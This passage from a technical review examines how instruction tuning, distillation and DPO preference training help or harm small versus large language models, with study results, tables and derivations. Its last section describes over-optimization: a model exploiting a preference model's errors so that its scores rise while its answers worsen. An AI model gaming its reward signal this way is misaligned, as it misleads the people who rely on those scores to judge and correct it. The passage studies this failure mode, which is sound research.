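The number of updates also affected the apparent benefit of mixing solutions. Li and colleagues used larger batches when training on mixtures, so those runs had only a tenth as many updates as their other runs. When Kajitsuka and colleagues trained the 7B student for the same number of updates on either the mixture or the strong teacher's solutions alone, the strong teacher's solutions worked as well or better.

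Kajitsuka and colleagues also tested distillation on tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three of them, for the smallest and largest students. Each test has about 100 questions.

| Task | Student | Before | After, 14B teacher | After, 72B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step arithmetic | 0.5B | 27 | 58 | 89 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 7B | 95 | 73 | 88 |
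| Counting objects | 0.5B | 48 | 53 | 40 |
| Counting objects | 7B | 82 | 55 | 56 |
| Resolving ambiguous pronouns | 0.5B | 29 | 53 | 41 |
| Resolving ambiguous pronouns | 7B | 75 | 87 | 88 |

The 0.5B student gained 62 points on arithmetic from a teacher 144 times its size, so it had room to learn the task and could learn it from a much stronger model. The 7B student had little left to gain on arithmetic and got worse with both teachers. On pronouns, however, the 0.5B student gained more from the weaker teacher, as the mismatch explanation predicts.

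The main experiment, on 15 tasks where the teachers far outperformed the students, also gave mixed results. Distillation usually helped. Where it helped consistently, the weaker teacher had an advantage with the smallest students on 8 of 11 tasks, but the teacher with short solutions had an advantage on only 2 of 10. When Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds on four tasks, no such advantage held up reliably.

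Other work also supports adapting the data to the student. *MI-Distillation* (2026) reports that small students do better when each is trained on solutions chosen for how informative and learnable they are for that student. According to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), when teachers blend a brief and a long reasoning style, their students typically do best with an intermediate blend. *MI-Distillation* also found that long solutions cause larger and more concentrated parameter updates than short ones, especially in larger students, so large updates alone can't explain why long solutions suit small students worse.

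If easier data stopped a small model from losing old abilities, that would not rule out limited capacity, because easier data may also require less capacity. Replay is a better test because it leaves the tuning data unchanged. A small model had enough capacity if it gets worse under ordinary tuning but learns the same data without loss when replay is added. If it still can't learn the data without losing old abilities, it probably lacked the capacity.

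None of these experiments tested both replay and answers written by a model of the same size in instruction tuning across a range of model sizes. For FLAN, this would require tuning the 8B model with and without replay, and on answers written by another 8B model, with the same number of updates each time. It is also unclear whether limited capacity, interference or training data explains the results of Anthropic's RLHF experiment, which used feedback from conversations with 52B models.

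## Current small models against their own base models

Meta's Llama 3 8B, from 2024, was pretrained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with about 15 for FLAN's 8B model. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) cites it as an example of developers going far beyond the older guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter. A small model with that much pretraining has more knowledge for tuning to bring out, but it may also lose more during tuning.

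Developers also tune these models far more heavily than Wei and colleagues tuned FLAN, usually adding preference training after instruction tuning. A difference between a released model and its base version therefore reflects several training stages. Differences in prompts can distort it further, as in the comparison by Harmon and colleagues. Two studies from 2026 gave base and tuned models the same prompts, although most of the models date from 2024.

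### Intent classification with the same prompts

Intent classification means working out what a user wants from a short request, such as "Set an alarm for 7am". In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 open models with 135M to 9B parameters on this task. They listed every permitted label in the prompt, 7 to 150 depending on the dataset, and told the model to reply with one label and nothing else. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the right label, ignoring small differences such as capitalization and punctuation.

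The average in the table covers eight datasets tested zero-shot, including MASSIVE (requests to a voice assistant) and MTOP (requests to a voice and messaging assistant). The average excludes ATIS, a set of questions about air travel, because its prompt contains five solved examples. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Pair | Average, base → tuned | Gain | Gain on MASSIVE | Gain on MTOP | Gain on ATIS, five examples |
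|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.5 → 27.4 | +6.9 | +10.8 | +11.4 | +1.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.0 → 27.9 | +5.9 | +13.8 | +23.2 | +4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | – | – | – | +10.1 | −48.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.8 → 63.2 | +9.4 | +2.8 | +4.4 | −5.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.5 → 50.8 | +2.3 | −16.6 | +26.4 | −56.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.0 → 62.5 | +2.5 | −7.0 | 0.0 | −33.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 56.5 → 66.0 | +9.5 | −2.8 | +13.8 | −8.2 |
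| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2 → 64.4 | +1.2 | −4.6 | +5.8 | −4.2 |

Ganesh and colleagues report that tuning raised the average score in all six comparable pairs, by 1.2 to 9.5 points. A seventh pair, at 1.5B, also improved, but they exclude it because its tuned version was given a longer form of one test. The paper lists two different MASSIVE scores for this tuned version, 46.9% and 58.0%, and the base version's 49.6% falls between them.

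On average, the two smallest models gained more than the 7B Qwen2.5 and the 8B Llama, unlike in FLAN, and on MASSIVE the pattern is nearly the reverse of FLAN's. The MASSIVE test has 500 requests, so a difference between two models has a standard error of about 3 points. The losses of the Mistral model and the 8B Llama could therefore be due to chance, but the 3B Llama's loss of 16.6 points is too large to be explained that way.

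An average can also depend heavily on one dataset. Without MTOP, the 3B Llama's average would have fallen by about 2.5 points instead of rising by 2.3. Its base version scored only 24.2% on MTOP, compared with 60.4% on MASSIVE, a similar task. The base version probably struggled to give MTOP's labels in the required form, which the tuned version managed more often.

On ATIS, where the prompt shows what an answer should look like, six of the eight base models scored higher than their tuned versions. This fits the results from FLAN and Anthropic's RLHF experiment, in which much of the zero-shot gain disappeared once the base model saw examples, but it does not explain the size of the losses. The correct label for 74.6% of the questions is "flight", so a model could score 74.6% by giving that answer every time, yet the tuned 3B Llama scored 31.4%. It could probably still recognise a question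 about a flight, but worded its answers in a way that the exact matching rejected. Ganesh and colleagues count invalid answers as wrong but do not report how many there were.

They conclude that, below 9B, instruction tuning matters more than a moderate increase in size. The tuned 3B Qwen2.5 scored higher than the untuned 7B version but only equalled the untuned 8B Llama. They tested models below 0.5B only in tuned form, so they did not measure the gains from tuning at those sizes.

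### Probabilities of good and bad answers in Qwen2.5

Another comparison of Qwen2.5 models does not depend on the wording of answers at all, because the models do not write any. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, used 5,120 prompts from RewardBench, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. For each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the model's score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens,

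$$S(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log Q(y \mid x),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $Q$ is the probability the model gives to the answer. The result is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher score. Guessing would give 50%.

The untuned models' scores rose from 61.5% at 0.5B to 72.6% at 7B. The table shows how many percentage points tuning added with a plain prompt and with Qwen2.5's chat format. Each comparison used the same format for the base and tuned models.

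| Size | Gain, plain prompt | Gain, chat format |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| 1.5B | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| 3B | +3.0 | +8.3 |
| 7B | +4.4 | +4.6 |

No model scored lower after tuning. With the plain prompt, the two larger models gained more than the two smaller ones, whose base and tuned scores have overlapping 95% confidence intervals. So within the same family, the bigger models gained more on this test, but the 7B model gained least on intent classification. With the chat format, the 3B model gained most.

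The test measures whether tuning made the kind of answer people prefer more probable relative to the alternative. Li warns that probability also depends on style, length and how common the words are, so a high probability is not the same as a preference. A model could improve on this test and still lose accuracy on school mathematics or reading comprehension.

### Very small models with little pretraining

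*CLASS-IT* (Capone, Bondielli and Lenci, October 2025) tested whether models of 100M and 140M parameters, smaller than even FLAN's smallest model, benefit from instruction tuning after training on roughly as many words as a ten-year-old child has heard. The decoder-only models were pretrained on about 91 million words of children's speech, books, film subtitles and similar text. They went through this text eight times, for a total of 728 million words, or only five to seven words per parameter.

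The tuning data consisted of telephone conversations and of questions and answers that a 3B Llama model wrote based on Simple Wikipedia. The models processed 180 million words in this stage, about a quarter as many as in pretraining and a far larger share than in FLAN.

To compare the models, Capone and colleagues trained each one further on individual language tasks, with up to 10,000 examples per task, and then measured its accuracy. They also tested the models zero-shot on grammar, general knowledge, forming new words, keeping track of objects in a text, and predicting how long people take to read particular words.

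On every task, at least one tuned version scored higher than the untuned model after further training on that task. The paper plots the scores in graphs and describes the differences as small and inconsistent. The result is weaker evidence for tuning than it sounds, because there were five tuned versions: one for each dataset alone, one for both datasets mixed, and one for each order of using them in turn. If tuning made no difference, at least one of the five would still beat the untuned model on a given task five times in six by chance.

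The two 140M versions tuned on one dataset after the other are more convincing evidence of a benefit, because they were the only models that scored above the group's average on every task. Instruction tuning made these models slightly better starting points for learning a task. This isn't a gain in the usual sense, since both the base and the tuned models were trained further before the test.

The zero-shot tests showed no consistent gain or loss. Capone and colleagues suggest that tuning may have shifted these models towards conversation and factual questions at the expense of general language skills. But most of these tests compare the probabilities that a model assigns to sentences or words, without requiring it to follow an instruction, so tuning could do little to improve the scores.

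### More predictable writing after tuning

Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, found a drawback of tuning that shrinks as models grow. The study gave 28 language models the beginnings of published stories, including fiction from *The New Yorker*. Each model wrote a continuation as long as the author's next sentence. The study then used the same model to measure how unlikely each of the two texts was.

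A token's surprise is its negative log-probability under the model. A token with a probability of one half has a surprise of about 0.69, and one with a probability of one quarter has twice that, about 1.39. The next table shows the average surprise of the human author's text divided by that of the model's own text, for the *New Yorker* stories. A value of 2 means the human text was twice as surprising per token.

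| Model | Surprise ratio, base → tuned | Increase | Context gap, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.18 → 3.01 | 38% | 1.70 → 1.89 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 2.19 → 2.48 | 13% | 1.63 → 1.77 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2.15 → 2.32 | 8% | 1.55 → 1.64 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.20 → 3.30 | 50% | 1.81 → 2.20 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2.15 → 2.99 | 39% | 1.66 → 1.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.21 → 3.90 | 76% | 2.06 → 1.95 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.15 → 3.29 | 53% | 1.91 → 1.87 |
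| Gemma 3 27B | 2.33 → 3.60 | 55% | 1.78 → 1.94 |

Tuning widened the difference between human and model writing in all three families, most of all in the smallest model of each. In OLMo 2, a family of open models, the increase falls steadily with size. In Google's Gemma 3, the increase is slightly larger at 27B than at 12B, although Sui states that it also falls steadily with size. On a second collection of stories, the increase for Gemma 3 is about 55% at 12B and 59% at 27B.

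The last column shows how much more strongly a model's own continuation depends on the preceding story than the author's does. Sui treats this as better evidence than the surprise ratio, because surprise is usually low when a model scores text it has just generated. By this measure, tuning changed OLMo's larger models less than its smaller ones, but it narrowed the gap in the two smaller Gemma models and widened it in the largest. The claim that tuning harms larger models less therefore holds for OLMo by both measures, but for Gemma only partly and by only one measure.

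A higher surprise ratio means that the model's writing has become more predictable to the model, compared with what a professional wrote. This is not a loss of benchmark accuracy, and predictability may even help when a question has one right answer. Surprise is also only weakly correlated with writing quality. When Sui rated the passages with a model trained on experts' judgements, the average correlation between surprise and quality was 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for model text.

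Tuning does not always raise the ratio. The ratio fell slightly in the 8B Llama 3.1, from 2.17 to 2.13, and in the 24B Mistral Small, from 2.12 to 2.07. An 8B model can thus avoid a drawback that tuning causes in a 27B model from another developer.

### When more pretraining makes tuning more harmful

Springer and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining text, which none of these comparisons does. They used OLMo-1B, an earlier OLMo model whose developers published copies from different points in pretraining, and tuned copies that had been trained on between 0.04 and 3 trillion tokens. One tuning dataset was Anthropic's collection of human preferences, from which they used only the preferred answers, as in ordinary instruction tuning. For each copy, they chose the learning rate that produced the best answers to instructions.

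The base model kept improving until the end of pretraining, but the tuned model did not. After tuning on Anthropic's data, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 2% lower on benchmarks such as ARC than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, in which another language model judges answers to instructions. It performed about as well as a copy pretrained on half as much text. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

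Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its parameters. To test this, they pretrained models of 15M to 90M parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and then added random noise to the parameters:

$$\tilde\theta = \theta + \epsilon.$$

The same amount of noise $\epsilon$ did more damage to the models with longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Pretraining improves the base model quickly at first, so the tuned model improves as well. Later, the damage can grow faster than the base model improves. If further pretraining raises the base score by 2 points but increases the damage from tuning by 3 points, the tuned model scores 1 point lower.

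In a simplified network, more pretraining can lead to a worse result after tuning. The network learns features one after another, and tuning changes only those it has already begun to learn. Suppose the best strength for a feature is 1 on the pretraining task and 3 on the tuning task. If pretraining stops before the network begins to learn the feature, tuning leaves its strength at 0, and the squared error on the pretraining task is $(1-0)^2 = 1$. If pretraining continues until the network has learned the feature, that error falls to 0, but tuning then raises the strength to 3 and the error to $(3-1)^2 = 4$.

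A lower learning rate during tuning reduces the damage, but it may also prevent the model from learning the new task well. Springer and colleagues found that choosing the best rate for the new task did not always prevent the decline. In the 30M models, very long pretraining still led to worse performance on ordinary text after tuning on mathematics, code and two classification tasks.

### The role of the learning rate

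The later OLMo-1B copies had trained on more text and also at lower learning rates, because developers usually lower the rate as pretraining goes on. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the problem mainly to this decline.

Their argument concerns sharpness, which measures how steeply the error rises when the parameters move away from their best values. In the simplest case, with one parameter $x$ and sharpness $s$, the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}sx^2$. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes $x$ to

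$$x_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta s)\,x.$$

This brings $x$ closer to zero only if $\eta s$ is less than 2. Training can therefore settle only where the sharpness is below 2,000 at a learning rate of 0.001, or below 20,000 at 0.0001. When tuning later moves the parameter by a given distance, the error rises in proportion to the sharpness, so the increase can be up to ten times as large after training at the lower rate.

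Real language models are trained with more complicated methods, and Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that these models behave this way. Springer and colleagues also found that large parameter changes did considerably more damage than sharpness alone would predict. In their own small models, longer pretraining led to more damage even though the learning rate fell to zero in every run. A difference in the final rate cannot explain the extra damage, although the longer runs also spent more steps at low rates.

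If the learning rate is the main cause, developers could train small models on just as much text and avoid some of the harm. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes this case, and its experiments include 1B models pretrained on 2 trillion tokens.

Rofin and colleagues also tuned four 1B base models (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Gemma 3 and Hubble) on Anthropic's preferred answers and compared their general abilities before and after on six tasks. Tuning lowered the scores of all four. When two versions had learned the tuning data equally well, the one trained at a higher learning rate had lost more.

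They explain the difference by what happens in each step. Doubling a step's size roughly doubles the change in the model's internal responses but less than doubles the improvement in its fit to the tuning data. Suppose a small step changes the responses by 1 unit and improves the fit by 1, while a step four times as large changes them by 4 and improves the fit by 2.5. Improving the fit by 5 then takes either five small steps, which change the responses by a total of 5, or two large ones, which change them by a total of 8.

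These losses show that recent 1B models can still get worse from simple instruction tuning. But all four models were the same size, so the results are not evidence that small models lose where large ones gain. The tuning was also harsher than a developer's would normally be, since it used one dataset and continued until the models overfitted, meaning they had begun to learn the particular examples instead of anything general. The base models were tested without the chat format, so part of the loss may also come from the prompts.

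### Whether more pretraining has moved the crossover

The extra pretraining text could have moved the crossover to smaller sizes by giving small models more abilities for tuning to bring out. The gains of even the 0.5B and 1B models on the intent tests are consistent with this. But a small model can gain without such long pretraining, as the 4.8B decoder-only model in the 2022 architecture study did.

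The sensitivity found in OLMo-1B would move the crossover the other way. When tuning teaches nothing useful for a test, the tuned score is the base score minus the damage, so the gain is negative and equal in size to the damage. The gain falls as soon as the damage grows, which can happen long before the tuned score declines. Between 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens, OLMo-1B's gain on the affected benchmarks fell by more than 2 points because the base score rose while the tuned score dropped.

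Both effects can occur in the same model because they appear on different tests. The benchmarks in the OLMo-1B experiment included five solved examples, which showed the base model what kind of answer to give, so tuning had less to add. The intent tests were zero-shot and required an exact label. Tuning could improve a heavily pretrained 1B model on such a test and worsen it on the benchmarks, so no single crossover size would apply to both.

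Springer and colleagues saw no catastrophic overtraining in a 7B OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but this doesn't establish that larger models are less prone to it, because the 7B model had far fewer training tokens per parameter than the 1B model. Three trillion tokens are about 3,000 per parameter for the 1B model and only about 430 for the 7B one. The 1B model's scores after tuning began to fall long after it had passed 430 tokens per parameter. A 7B model would need about 21 trillion tokens to reach 3,000 per parameter, and only a comparison at that point could separate the effect of model size from the effect of text per parameter.

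## Preference training of small models since 2023

Springer et al. and Rofin et al. tuned their 1B models only on the preferred answers in Anthropic's data. Since 2023, many developers have also trained on the rejected answers, using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO avoids two problems that may have added to the small models' benchmark losses in Anthropic's 2022 experiment: unstable reinforcement learning and a preference model that may have judged small models' answers less reliably. The few experiments that apply DPO to small models show little sign that it lowers benchmark scores, but the smallest models also gained little from it.

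### How DPO works

DPO has the same goal as RLHF, which is to raise the preference score $r$ without moving far from the starting model $\pi_0$. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, set out the derivation. For a given score and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

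where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities of all answers to prompt $x$ add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

A language model's own probabilities therefore imply a score for every answer, which makes a separate preference model unnecessary. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into RLHF's formula for the probability that people prefer one answer gives the DPO loss:

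$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and each answer starts with a probability of 2%. The loss is then $\log 2$, or about 0.693. If training raises the preferred answer to 4% and lowers the rejected one to 1%, the loss falls to 0.626.

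In RLHF as practiced in 2022, the language model generated new answers throughout training, and a preference model scored them. DPO uses a fixed set of answer pairs, which makes it almost as simple as supervised tuning. Those answers may come from other models, often larger ones, so a small model can still be training on data poorly suited to it.

The loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. If the preferred answer fell from 2% to 1% and the rejected one from 2% to 0.25%, the loss would again be 0.626, even though the model had become less likely to give either answer. Viano and colleagues cite several studies of this side effect. They also point out that both answers in a pair may be good, and that imitating both would then make more sense.

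### Gains and costs from 500M to 7B

Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) report in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* that DPO helped smaller models less. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates a model's answers, DPO raised the rating of the 7B Mistral model by 0.34 and that of the 1.8B Danube2 by 0.07, and lowered that of the 500M Danube3 by 0.02. They call this an alignment tax, but they measured how good the answers seemed to GPT-4, whereas Bai and colleagues had found a loss of benchmark accuracy.

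Their full results are less regular. They instruction-tuned each model on about 10,000 examples and then applied DPO with one of two preference datasets, DPO-MIX-7K or HelpSteer2. The table shows the gain from the DPO stage alone. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of a comparison model. Here the comparison model is a version of the same model trained with the researchers' own method.

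| Model | MT-Bench, DPO-MIX-7K | MT-Bench, HelpSteer2 | AlpacaEval, DPO-MIX-7K | AlpacaEval, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube3 500M | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.7 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.11 | +0.09 | +8.1 | +2.5 |
| Danube2 1.8B | +0.07 | +0.10 | +2.8 | +0.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | +0.03 | +0.25 | +7.2 | +14.6 |

The 500M model gained essentially nothing. With HelpSteer2, the 7B model gained the most on both tests, but with DPO-MIX-7K, the 1B model did slightly better than the 7B model. The models come from different families, and the tables include no margins of error, so the results are only moderate evidence that larger models gain more from DPO.

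Gao and colleagues also report the 1B Llama's scores on six standard benchmarks, which can help show whether preference training made the model worse at other tasks. The table shows the change in percentage points from the instruction-tuned model.

| Test | DPO-MIX-7K | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| HellaSwag | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.3 | +4.4 |
| MMLU | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Winogrande | +0.8 | +1.6 |
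| GSM8K | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| Average | +0.7 | +0.5 |

The average rose only because of TruthfulQA. Without it, the average change would be about zero with DPO-MIX-7K and −0.3 with HelpSteer2, too little to count as a clear loss. The model started at only 6.8% on GSM8K, so it could not have lost much there. But it started at 68% on HellaSwag and stayed there, whereas plain RLHF had lowered the 1.3B InstructGPT model's score on the same test by 4.2 points. The true starting scores may be a little different, because the paper lists identical benchmark scores for the starting model and for a version trained further on preferred answers, probably by mistake.

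### DPO on right and wrong answers in models of about 0.1B

Two studies from 2026 applied DPO to even smaller models, mostly with pairs of right and wrong answers instead of human preferences. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) used the 124M version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. One task, with 283,000 training examples, was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. In each pair, the preferred answer was the correct label and the rejected answer was the wrong one.

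| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised only | 89.87 |
| DPO only | 89.46 |
| 3 rounds of supervised tuning, then DPO | 89.77 |
| 9 rounds of supervised tuning, then DPO | 90.05 |

Adding DPO to the best supervised model raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, or about 73 of the 40,430 question pairs in the development set. Feng and Yang also used this set to pick the best version of the model from each run. They ran each setup once and caution against treating the differences as statistically significant. In an earlier run to choose the settings, DPO with the same supervised model and settings reached 89.75%, slightly less than supervised tuning alone.

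DPO added little here because its loss is almost the same as the supervised loss when there are only two labels. Let $\Delta$ be the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. The supervised loss is then $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, and the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta(\Delta - \Delta_0))$, where $\Delta_0$ is the value of $\Delta$ before DPO. Both losses fall as $\Delta$ grows. A larger model would probably gain little from DPO on this task too.

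The other task was to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with Shakespeare's own lines as the preferred answer and the model's as the rejected one. The score measures how closely the characters of a continuation match the original. DPO added 0.19 points with 97 pairs and 0.28 with 65 pairs, but nothing with 325 pairs built from 65 prompts. Neither gain exceeds the standard deviation of the supervised model's score between random seeds, which was 0.28. Feng and Yang suggest that preference training becomes effective only with a large enough model and enough data, but they tested a single model size and very few poems.

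Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *MedLLM*, pretrained a 0.1B medical model on about 29.5 billion tokens of general text and then on a medical subset of it. They tuned a separate copy for each medical test that has training questions, then applied DPO with the correct answer as preferred and each wrong answer as rejected. For the medical part of MMLU, which has no training questions, they used the copy trained on MedMCQA. All the tests have four options per question except PubMedQA, which asks yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts.

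| Test | Supervised | After DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, medical subjects | 29.7 | 32.4 | +2.7 |
| PubMedQA | 57.9 | 58.2 | +0.3 |
| MedMCQA | 33.9 | 34.9 | +1.0 |
| MedQA | 26.6 | 28.1 | +1.5 |
| Average | 37.0 | 38.4 | +1.4 |

The paper's text mentions a slight loss on MMLU, but its tables show the largest gain there. Each MMLU score has a margin of error of about one point, so even that gain could be partly luck. DPO also added training beyond the supervised stage, and the study has no version that received the same amount of extra supervised training instead. Some of the 1.4 points may therefore have come from longer training.

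DPO changed the model's probabilities much more than its accuracy. The average difference in log-probability between right and wrong answers rose from 0.104 to 0.540, so a right answer was typically 1.7 times as probable as a wrong one, up from 1.1 times. Accuracy depends only on which answer is most probable. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.3 on one question and trails by 0.1 on another. If training changes these to a lead of 1.1 and a deficit of 0.05, the average margin grows more than fivefold, but the model still gets one question right and one wrong.

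Rahman and colleagues conclude that DPO at this size sharpens distinctions the model can already make and does not supply missing knowledge. This agrees with the RLHF results of 2022, where larger models probably benefited because they had better answers to choose from. But Rahman and colleagues did not apply DPO to a larger medical model, which might have shown the same large change in probabilities and small change in accuracy.

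### A larger aligned model as teacher

Gao and colleagues attribute the weak effect of DPO on small models to limited capacity. Their own method uses the same preference data but gives small models more detailed guidance, so it partly tests this explanation. They train a larger teacher model with DPO and keep a copy from before that training. They compare the two versions to measure how DPO changed the teacher's probability for each possible next token. They show that this change can serve as an estimate of the advantage, which in reinforcement learning is how much better a choice is than the average choice.

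The student model writes its own answers, and at each position it learns to favour tokens that DPO made more probable in the teacher. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{supervised}} - \gamma \sum_t \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\, \log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(a \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(a \mid s_t)},$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt with the answer so far, $a$ is a possible next token, $\pi$ is the student, and the other two models are the teacher after and before DPO. The supervised term trains the student on the preferred answers, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the teacher's guidance. Suppose DPO raised one token from 20% to 40% in the teacher and lowered another from 40% to 20%. The logarithms are then +0.69 and −0.69, so the student reduces its loss by shifting probability from the second token to the first.

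The best version adds an earlier stage in which the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities on both preferred and rejected answers. The table compares MT-Bench ratings after training on DPO-MIX-7K.

| Student | Teacher | Before | DPO | Teacher-guided, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube3 500M | Mistral 7B | 2.54 | 2.52 | 2.75 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.29 | 3.40 | 4.02 |
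| Danube2 1.8B | Mistral 7B | 3.80 | 3.87 | 4.40 |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | 4.26 | 4.29 | 5.08 |

Every student model gained more than it did with DPO, and the 1B and 1.8B models gained several times as much, so these two had the capacity to improve more than they did with DPO. The 1B model's benchmark average also rose by about a point with both preference datasets, so the larger gain in ratings didn't reduce its overall performance. Capacity may still limit gains at 500M, where the gain was only 0.21.

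Part of the improvement could come from imitating a better model rather than from learning preferences. Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing the DPO-trained teacher in the imitation stage with one that had only supervised tuning. The 1.8B student's rating fell from 4.09 to 3.63, below its starting value, so the teacher's preference training did contribute. The comparison with plain DPO may still overstate the new method's advantage, because they describe a search over six values of $\gamma$ but no similar search over settings for DPO.

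Another test with the 1.8B student is relevant to the mismatch in Anthropic's experiment, where small models learned from judgements of a 52B model's answers. A student trained with guidance on the teacher's answers won only 30.5% of comparisons with the normal version, which was trained with guidance on its own answers. This supports the idea that a small model learns better from feedback on answers like its own. However, a student trained with guidance on the dataset's rejected answers won 49.1% of comparisons, so the answers need not come from the student itself and perhaps only need to resemble what it would write.

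### One recipe for every size

Researchers often use the same learning rate, number of steps and penalty for every model in a comparison so that only size differs. But the best settings can depend on size, in which case the result partly reflects which model the settings suit. The gains in this table are invented.

| Learning rate | Gain, 1B | Gain, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| low | 0 | +3 |
| high | +2 | −2 |

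At the low rate only the large model improves, and at the high rate it gets worse. An experiment with just one of these rates would therefore not show that both models gain, by 2 and 3 points, when each is trained at its best rate.

Viano and colleagues trained SmolLM2, a family of small open models, at 135M, 360M and 1.7B parameters. They had already compared several kinds of preference training on models with 7B and 8B parameters, but they had to tune the methods again for the smaller models because the best settings for any method could be very different.

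They measured the difference for their own method, which extends DPO with ratings of the answers. Its loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,\Delta - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,\Delta_{\text{rating}}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss and $\Delta_{\text{rating}}$ is how much higher the preferred answer's rating is. A smaller $\beta_1$ gives the ratings more influence. The best value was 0.1 for Zephyr, a 7B model, and 0.005 for the 1.7B SmolLM2. The loss only falls below $\log 2$ once $\Delta$ exceeds $\Delta_{\text{rating}}/\beta_1$, so the small model did best with a target twenty times as far from its starting point.

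The results for Zephyr show how much such a choice matters. These are the percentages of AlpacaEval comparisons it won.

| $\beta_1$ | Win rate |
|---|---|
| before training | 15.1 |
| 1 | 11.7 |
| 0.1 | 23.4 |
| 0.025 | 17.8 |
| 0.01 | 16.0 |
| 0.008 | 15.2 |

Preference training helped, did nothing or did harm, depending on one setting. Setting values close to the best for the small model gave the 7B model almost no gain. With a related method, the worst setting lowered Zephyr's win rate to 2.4% and the best raised it to 23.5%. A wrong setting can therefore cause losses as large as any that researchers have attributed to model size.

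The ranking of the methods also changed with model size. The ratings method clearly beat all the others at 1.7B, was about level with two other methods at 360M and came third at 135M. Viano and colleagues note that SmolLM2 models reached higher win rates than the 7B and 8B models. Each model competed against its own starting version, so the higher rates don't mean that small models benefit more. The SmolLM2 runs appear to have started from base models, which are easier to beat than the instruction-tuned versions used at 7B and 8B.

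Retuning at each size avoids the problem only if the search for settings is comparably thorough at every size. Small models take less compute to train, so researchers can try many more settings on them, which could make small models look better than they are. Conversely, applying a large model's recipe unchanged to a small model would tend to exaggerate the small model's performance losses. Wei and colleagues seem to have used one recipe at all sizes for FLAN, so both kinds of error are possible.

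### Over-optimization and model size

Over-optimization occurs when a language model exploits a preference model's errors so much that its answers get worse while their scores keep rising. It can also happen with methods that have no separate preference model, because the scores or guidance they use may be just as imperfect. When Gao and colleagues increased $\gamma$ for their 1.8B student, the answers' scores from a preference model not used in training rose until $\gamma$ reached 3, then fell.

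If small models over-optimize sooner, the same amount of preference training would harm them more. The direct evidence is old and covers few model sizes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint, summarises two studies. In 2022, Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that over-optimization depended only weakly on the size of the language model, although they tested just two sizes. They also found that larger preference models led to better answers. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found that with DPO and similar methods, a 6.9B model over-optimized less than a 1B model.

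These findings are compatible. In RLHF, a small language model can be trained with a large preference model. In DPO, the language model itself supplies the score, so a small one may learn the preferences less accurately, leaving more errors for training to exploit. This would put small models at a disadvantage in DPO and help explain why they gained more with a larger teacher.

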